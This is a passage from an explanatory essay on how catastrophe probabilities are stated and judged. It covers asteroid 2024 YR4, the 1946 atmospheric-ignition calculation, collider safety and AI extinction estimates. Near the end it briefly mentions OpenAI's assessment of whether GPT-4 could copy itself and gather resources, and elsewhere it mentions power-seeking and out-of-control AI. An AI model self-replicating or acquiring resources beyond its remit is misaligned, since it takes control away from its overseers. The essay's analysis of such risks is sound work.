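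Newspapers often called the asteroid 2024 YR4 a "city-killer", which describes what an impact could do but not how likely one was. The nickname is more frightening than the 3% chance of impact, and a reader could remember the nickname and forget the number.

#### The Moon

By June 2025 the asteroid's possible positions formed a shorter line that crossed the Moon, and the chance of a lunar impact was 4.3%. The Moon is only about a quarter as wide as the Earth, so the line had to be much shorter for the chance to get that high. The asteroid had faded from view by then, and the figure did not change for months. An impact would not have endangered people on the ground, but debris could have damaged satellites.

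Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look at the asteroid. Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit realized that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it sooner, and observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. It was about as bright as an almond at the distance of the Moon. Their measurements ruled out an impact.

Strickland says the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon, while Discover says 13,200 miles, or about 21,200 km. The difference is roughly the Moon's radius, so one distance is probably measured from the Moon's centre and the other from its surface. ESA's figure of "more than 20 000 km" is consistent with both.

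On 28 September 2026, more than six months after the all-clear, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 still repeated the 4.3% in *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026). The article also said that the Webb telescope had approval to look again before 2028. It credited CNN, which had reported the all-clear in March. The 4.3% had once been a sound estimate, so a reader who checked its source would have found a good one. Only a date attached to the number could have shown that it was no longer current.

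Two weeks earlier, Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, had estimated the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres and stated that the February observations rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon "for at least 100 years". That statement specifies the event, the period and the evidence.

### A model statement

Qualifications tend to disappear when they are in a different sentence from the number. It is safer to put the event, the period, the conditions, the kind of number and the main uncertainty into one sentence that a journalist can quote. For the asteroid, it could have read:

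> From observations up to mid-February 2025, astronomers estimate a 3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 will hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and expect that further observations will probably reduce this to zero.

The word "estimate" shows that the 3% is a point estimate, not a limit. The opening date matters because the figure depends on what astronomers knew at the time. Seeing that date, readers in September 2026 would have known to look for a newer figure.

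The ignition story needs a larger change. A typical version is that physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. An accurate sentence has no probability in it:

In 1946, Los Alamos physicists assessed whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by calculating a safety margin, without giving a probability. They calculated that air at any temperature would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplied it, so fusion could outpace the loss only if nitrogen fused over 60% more readily than they had assumed.

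The claim applies to any single explosion, so it needs no end date. The number is a safety factor, and the last clause gives the error that would overturn it. The sentence leaves out the physicists' other doubt, that air might burn in some way they had not considered. A writer with more space should add it.

For AI, a common claim is that experts see a 3% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure could come from the Institute's tournament, which, as Hadshar reports, counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000. The full version might be:

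In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated, as a percentage, the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100, whatever the pace of AI progress. The median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Readers learn from the first four words how the Institute asked, which might have greatly affected the answers. "Gave" marks both numbers as degrees of belief. Readers can see how far the forecasters disagreed because both groups are included. "Whatever the pace of AI progress" means that the forecasters had to allow for both slow and fast progress.

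Editors usually shorten a sentence from the end, so the order of the clauses matters. If an editor cuts the ignition sentence at the first comma, readers still learn that the physicists gave no probability. If an editor cuts the AI sentence after "extinction", readers lose the definition and the remark about the pace of progress, but they still get the date, the source and the disagreement.

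## Telling a reasoned probability from a rhetorical one

A carefully worded sentence can still contain a number that somebody made up. Eight questions help tell whether a figure is a reasoned probability or a rhetorical one. Four are about where the number came from, and four are about what would change it or follow from it. Few figures do well on all eight, and one that does badly may still be right.

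### Where the number came from

The first question is what event the number describes, by what date and under what conditions. If the speaker can't say, there is little point in examining the number further.

The next question is whether the number is a point estimate, an upper bound, an acceptance threshold or a credence. Even careful writers mix these up. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) writes that NASA's managers "aimed for" a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Shuttle, but Feynman had reported that the managers believed this was the risk. Price turned an estimate into a threshold, and Dudley did the reverse with Buck's number.

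The third question is whether a derivation fixes the number's size. Agreement can't replace a derivation, because people who agree may have read the same figure in the same place. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 241 models he tested answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers had ranged from 0% to 70% on the same question. But the models gave much the same estimate whether they reasoned at length or not at all, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasts. Kauk thinks they were probably echoing published figures.

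The fourth question is which inputs anyone has measured. A probability derived from guessed inputs is still a guess, however long the derivation, though a critic can at least see which inputs to dispute.

| Figure | Event | Kind of number | Derivation | Measured inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition safety factor, 1.6 | Self-sustaining fusion in hot air | Ratio of energies, not a probability | Yes | Few in 1946, the main one later |
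| Three in a million | An atomic bomb vaporizes the earth | Threshold, later quoted as an estimate | None found | None |
| Supernova bound for the Brookhaven collider, 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Strangelet disaster in ten years of running | Upper bound | Yes | Supernova rate, but not how strangelets behave |
| 2023 survey median, 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median of credences | Nobody asked for one | None |
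| Carlsmith's product, 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Credence built from six others | Yes | None |
| Tegmark's 90% | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat, no date | Conditional estimate | Mentioned in the press, but not set out there | Not stated |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 3.1% | Impact on Earth on 22 December 2032 | Point estimate | Yes | The asteroid's observed positions |

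Two of these figures are 5%, but Carlsmith's is more useful because readers can adjust the steps behind it. Someone who thinks developers will find most dangerous faults in testing can lower the probability of his third step and recalculate. That person could only disagree with the surveyed researchers' figure as a whole.

### What would change it

The fifth question is whether new evidence would move the number, and by how much. Probability theory sets a limit here. A catastrophe that follows a warning sign can't be more likely than a catastrophe of any sort, so

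P(catastrophe | sign) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(sign)

If you thought an event was 1% likely, seeing it happen can multiply your estimate of the risk of catastrophe by at most 100. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example that breaks this rule in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000, but the highest consistent estimate is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who would go up to 1 in 1,000 must have believed all along that the risk was at least 1 in 100,000. Asking people how they would react to news can therefore reveal that the number they gave was not what they believed.

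The sixth question is whether the number is more precise than its inputs. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps gives 5.1%, but the decimal comes from the multiplication, and he says his answer moves between 1% and 10%. Astronomers had better grounds for the decimal in 3.1% because they calculated it from measured positions.

The argument behind an estimate may also be wrong. This possibility hardly affects a risk of 5%, but it could add far more risk than a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows. Someone who states a credence should already have allowed for being wrong, but a listener can't tell whether they did.

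The last question is whether the speaker would act differently if the figure were ten times smaller or larger. For the asteroid the answer is yes, because at 0.31% the International Asteroid Warning Network would not have sent its warning. Brookhaven's safety report changed its bounds by a factor of ten between versions and still declared the collider safe, so that conclusion can't have been based on the bounds.

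A speaker whose conclusion wouldn't change if the probability were much smaller may still have a good case. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, lists his credences in several speculative ideas, including a 1% credence that physics beyond quantum theory will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. He says that credences a thousand times smaller could still justify research into these ideas, because the effects would be so large. If he is right, the exact figures don't matter, and he has told readers so. It is more worrying when someone presents a number as the reason to act but would draw the same conclusion from a much smaller one.

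| Figure | What would move it | Precision | Argument error | Would a factor of ten change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition safety factor | A larger nitrogen cross section (3.2 barns would bring it to 1) | Reasonable for a worst case | Admitted, but with no number | Yes, since at 0.16 air might burn |
| Three in a million | Nothing anyone has named | No inputs to compare it with | Not counted | By Buck's account, yes |
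| Supernova bound | Strangelets that decay before stars form would make it useless | Suits its inputs | Not counted | Not stated |
| Survey median | New opinions, or new wording | Answers cluster on round numbers | Left to each respondent | Nobody asked |
| Carlsmith's product | A new figure for any step | The 1% to 10% he also gives is more informative | Partly, with a point or two for routes that skip a step | Not stated |
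| Tegmark's 90% | Perhaps better tests of oversight | Hard to judge | Not reported | Probably not |
| Asteroid | Each new observation | Suits its inputs | Too small to matter beside 3% | Yes |

The "probably not" for Tegmark is an inference. A tenth of his 90% is 9%, which is still 3,000 times the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives as Compton's estimate, so he would presumably still want the safety rules he campaigns for. A number can matter a great deal to a decision without having any basis. Three in a million does badly on nearly every question but well on the last, because Compton supposedly would have stopped at a higher figure.

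### A tiny probability of something else

*Atmospheric Ignition*, a 2024 paper by three University of Leicester undergraduates (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea), puts the chance that the Trinity bomb would start a chain reaction in the air at 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 8 quintillion. Unlike the three-in-a-million figure, this one has a complete derivation, but the probability derived there is not the chance of ignition.

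The students first divided the bomb's energy by the heat capacity of its plutonium core, which gave a temperature of 101 billion kelvin, or 8.7 MeV. They then used a formula for quantum tunnelling:

P = e^(−√(E_G ÷ E))

Here E is the energy of the collision and E_G, the *Gamow energy*, depends on the charges and masses of the two nuclei. For nitrogen they calculated an E_G of 16,460 MeV. At a collision energy of 8.7 MeV, the square root of E_G ÷ E is about 43.5, and e^(−43.5) is roughly 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

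The formula gives the chance that two nuclei get through their mutual repulsion in a single collision. With the values that LA-602 used for air at 10 MeV, every cubic centimetre would have about 3 × 10²⁴ collisions a second. If each had a 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of fusion, nearly 400,000 a second would end in fusion. The event that the students called virtually impossible would therefore happen constantly, but the air still wouldn't burn, because so few reactions would release far less energy than the air was losing. Finding out whether air burns requires comparing the energy released with the energy lost, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did. Fotedar and colleagues left out that comparison because they took nitrogen's cross section to be unknown, although physicists had measured it in the 1950s and again in the 1970s.

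The number is doubtful even for a single collision. The formula treats nuclei as points that repel each other more strongly the closer they get. Real nuclei have a size, so they touch before their centres meet, which takes about 8.6 MeV according to LA-602. At 8.7 MeV they would have just enough energy to touch without tunnelling, so the chance should be far larger than 10⁻¹⁹.

The students' temperature is wrong in the other direction. They assumed that all the bomb's energy stays in the core as heat, but the air around a bomb reaches only roughly a million degrees, 100,000 times less than their figure. At a million degrees, their formula gives about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Halving their temperature makes the answer more than 60 million times smaller, so the "27" in 1.27 is false precision. They were right that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but the main reason is that the air doesn't get hot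 enough.

### "Near zero" and "not zero"

The students described their result as "in other words, zero". People often put small probabilities into words like these, and the words tend to get stronger as others repeat them. Johnson traces one example through the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Giddings and Mangano wrote that black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which allows for an insignificant risk. CERN's safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that such black holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's report "proof" that the collider was safe.

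"Not zero" can be just as rhetorical, and people use it to reassure as well as to frighten. CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that under quantum mechanics the probability of a pen falling through a table is "not identical to zero", but that nobody has ever seen it happen. The comparison made worries about the collider seem silly. Campaigners against a technology can say "the risk is not zero" about the same evidence to make the technology seem alarming. The phrase is also true of the pen, so it gives no reason to treat one danger differently from another.

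If a high figure such as Tegmark's 90% is badly wrong, people may be able to show it. Someone who says the risk is "not zero" will never have to retract the claim, and "near zero" is almost as hard to refute unless the speaker says how near.

### Should AI figures guide policy?

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on any of the existing probabilities of extinction by AI. They say that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these works for AI.

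An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. People estimating the risk from AI have looked for similar cases in the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in estimating how likely it is that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can make up for a lack of past cases when the system is purely physical. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There are no equations like those of physics for technological progress or for how governments will behave.

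A forecaster's record is little help in judging their estimates for very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

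This goes too far, because their calculation assumes true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so hardly any of the questions are about rare events. Suppose someone asked both forecasters about 1,000 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster would say 1% every time and expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none would. Researchers can therefore detect the habit if they ask about enough rare events. But a forecaster who did well on questions about lightning and bee stings might still be wrong about AI.

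Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Their main concern, though, is legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a probability produced without a method provides one.

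Some people claim that unique events have no probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments in public debates about AI, records two speakers who held that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. By that rule, nobody could call the ignition of the atmosphere unlikely either, since it has never happened.

#### Decisions imply probabilities

One reply is that a government's decisions imply probabilities even when it refuses to state them. Suppose a government normally pays up to $1 million to save a life, but turns down a $40 billion programme that would halve the chance of a catastrophe killing eight billion people. It is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe were below 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the programme would save 0.00001 × ½ × 8 billion = 40,000 lives on average, at $1 million each.

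Hickman finds hidden numbers of this sort in Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is "negligible" and suit "a range of possible estimates", so she asks what range they mean. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. They come close to giving a figure when they comment on Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

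The reply shows that every policy implies a probability, but not that anyone knows the true one. In the example, the government also needs to know that the programme would halve the risk, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. The calculation does provide a break-even point, and it is often easier to judge whether a risk is above or below 1 in 100,000 than to say what it is.

Hickman adds that changes in a forecast can be useful. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Those forecasters could respond to fresh news of troops and diplomacy. For AI, even the best warning signs that sceptics and worried experts could think of in 2023 were expected to shift their estimates only a little.

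Others object that a percentage claims more knowledge than anyone has. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability describes how likely each outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate. A coin you know is fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does one you suspect is biased without knowing which way. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. But a minister who is about to ban something also needs to know how much evidence is behind the probability, and has to ask for that separately.

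#### Who has to prove what

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof is heavier for people who want to restrict others' freedom, who have to justify their figures.

Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss a risk. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. He criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe in a 2023 editorial, arguing that its editors could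 not have been certain enough to do so.

He uses airlines as a rough standard. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of an AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, even that risk would mean 800 expected deaths. By this standard, a credible 0.1% would be 10,000 times over the limit, so the case for action doesn't depend on accepting Tegmark's 90% or even Carlsmith's 5%.

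Price admits that the probabilities will be rough and disputed, but says people who have to choose must work with what they have. His argument is convincing as a reason to investigate but weaker as a reason for any particular policy, because the same low bar applies to the policy's own risks. If restricting AI had even a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by leaving the technology to the most reckless developers, then by his principle people would have to take that seriously too. They would then have to compare the two risks, which would take at least rough numbers.

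Häggström is more concerned with who bears the risk. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Nearly any passenger would refuse, but the driver asks first. The heads of AI companies, Häggström writes, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. An acceptance threshold such as Aaronson's 2% establishes only what risk Aaronson would accept for himself.

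Häggström concedes that consent can't work as it does in medicine, because no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He wants voters who know about the risk to decide democratically instead, and thinks developers should have to show the danger is small before they release a system.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he is asking what some people may impose on others without good evidence. They worry about a state that imposes restrictions, while he worries about companies that impose a danger. A more accurate probability would not settle that disagreement, although the disagreement would probably matter less if everyone accepted a very high or very low probability.

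### Pascal's mugging at 1% and at one in a trillion

An argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge loss can prove too much. Suppose the stranger in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named, threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, and you give his story a one in a trillion chance of being true. The expected number of deaths is then

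10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000

and the wallet seems a small price. If you still refuse, he can add three zeros. He never has to offer any evidence, because a bigger threat has the same effect on the sum.

The weak point in the mugger's argument is the probability of one in a trillion. Nobody can tell whether the chance is that or a trillion times less, and it may be just as likely that the mugger will kill people if you do pay. Kent says that people need to be confident of a lower bound on the probability and a limit on the size of the effect before they let such a calculation sway them. They should also look for other hypotheses that would score as high. The mugger's victim has no lower bound above zero, and could invent any number of rival threats.

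A 1% risk of catastrophe is serious even without counting quadrillions of people. Häggström's passengers refuse a 1% risk with only a few lives at stake, and a 1% risk of killing everyone alive today comes to 80 million expected deaths. Price considers Pascal's mugging irrelevant to AI because the probabilities claimed there are "very far from tiny".

But a mugger could claim a probability of 1% as easily as one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% would have drastic consequences for policy, which is why they want to know what the estimate is based on. For AI, it is based on a set of arguments, some evidence from existing systems and the opinions of many people who know the field. That is much better support than a stranger's word, though much worse than a telescope's measurements. Pascal's mugging is therefore a poor objection to acting on a 1% risk from AI, although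 doubting the 1% itself is a separate and reasonable objection.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a risk is credible if there is "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology, not of extinction. If such a technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%.

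There is no agreed line between these extremes. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk from a new AI model would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. Yet he won't call the release wrong on that basis alone, because he thinks calculating expected deaths is already questionable at such a small probability. If he also counted the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, the total would be 10 billion. With some still larger estimates of future populations, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths, and the method would then rule out crossing a street.

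A practical check is to count only people alive today, divide the probability by ten and see whether the case for acting still holds. It does for a 1% chance that everyone dies, because even at 0.1% the expected toll is about eight million deaths. If the case depends on trillions of future people, or disappears when the probability falls from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion, it is close to Pascal's mugging.

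### Rough numbers, invented numbers and alternatives

A rough number may be wrong by a factor of ten, but whoever produced it can say what went into it and why it isn't a thousand times smaller. An invented number has no inputs, so nobody can say how far wrong it might be. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask, "Why not a tenth of that?" Feynman could have defended his 1 in 50 for mature solid-fuel rockets by citing the count of past failures he started from. If Compton made up three in a million, as Bethe suspected, he would have had no basis for an answer.

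A range is more useful than a single figure when the inputs are uncertain by large factors. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps in a chain could differ by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and you think the probability of each is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%. There are nine equally likely combinations, with products from 0.01% to 100%. Their median is 1%, but their mean is 13.7%. A person who hears only the mean won't realize that six of the nine combinations give a risk of 1% or less. Someone deciding whether to go ahead should still care about the mean, because it includes the one case in nine in which catastrophe is certain. The best answer gives the median, the mean and the range.

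A ranking is enough when people have to decide what to work on first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT study, reports that its 272 experts mostly gave similar middle scores for expected harm but disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misaligned AI. Ranking the risks by severity avoids some of that dispute, but it can't show whether any of them is acceptable or whether money would reduce the worst one. The experts did not assess how well the remedies would work, and a moderate risk that is easy to fix may deserve attention before a severe one that isn't.

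When any honest range would run from almost zero to almost certainty, it is best to say plainly that the probability is unknown. Discussion of the risk can still continue, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment and which measures would help under most of the plausible conditions.

Admitting ignorance can also be rhetorical, if the speaker then carries on as before. Häggström quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström compares this to the last page of LA-602, which calls for more work, and says the Trinity test went ahead despite such doubts. LA-602 is dated a year after the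 test, though the doubts may have been the same in 1945.

LA-602 is still a good example of how to admit ignorance, because a reader can use it to work out how large the missing cross section would have to be to overturn its conclusion.
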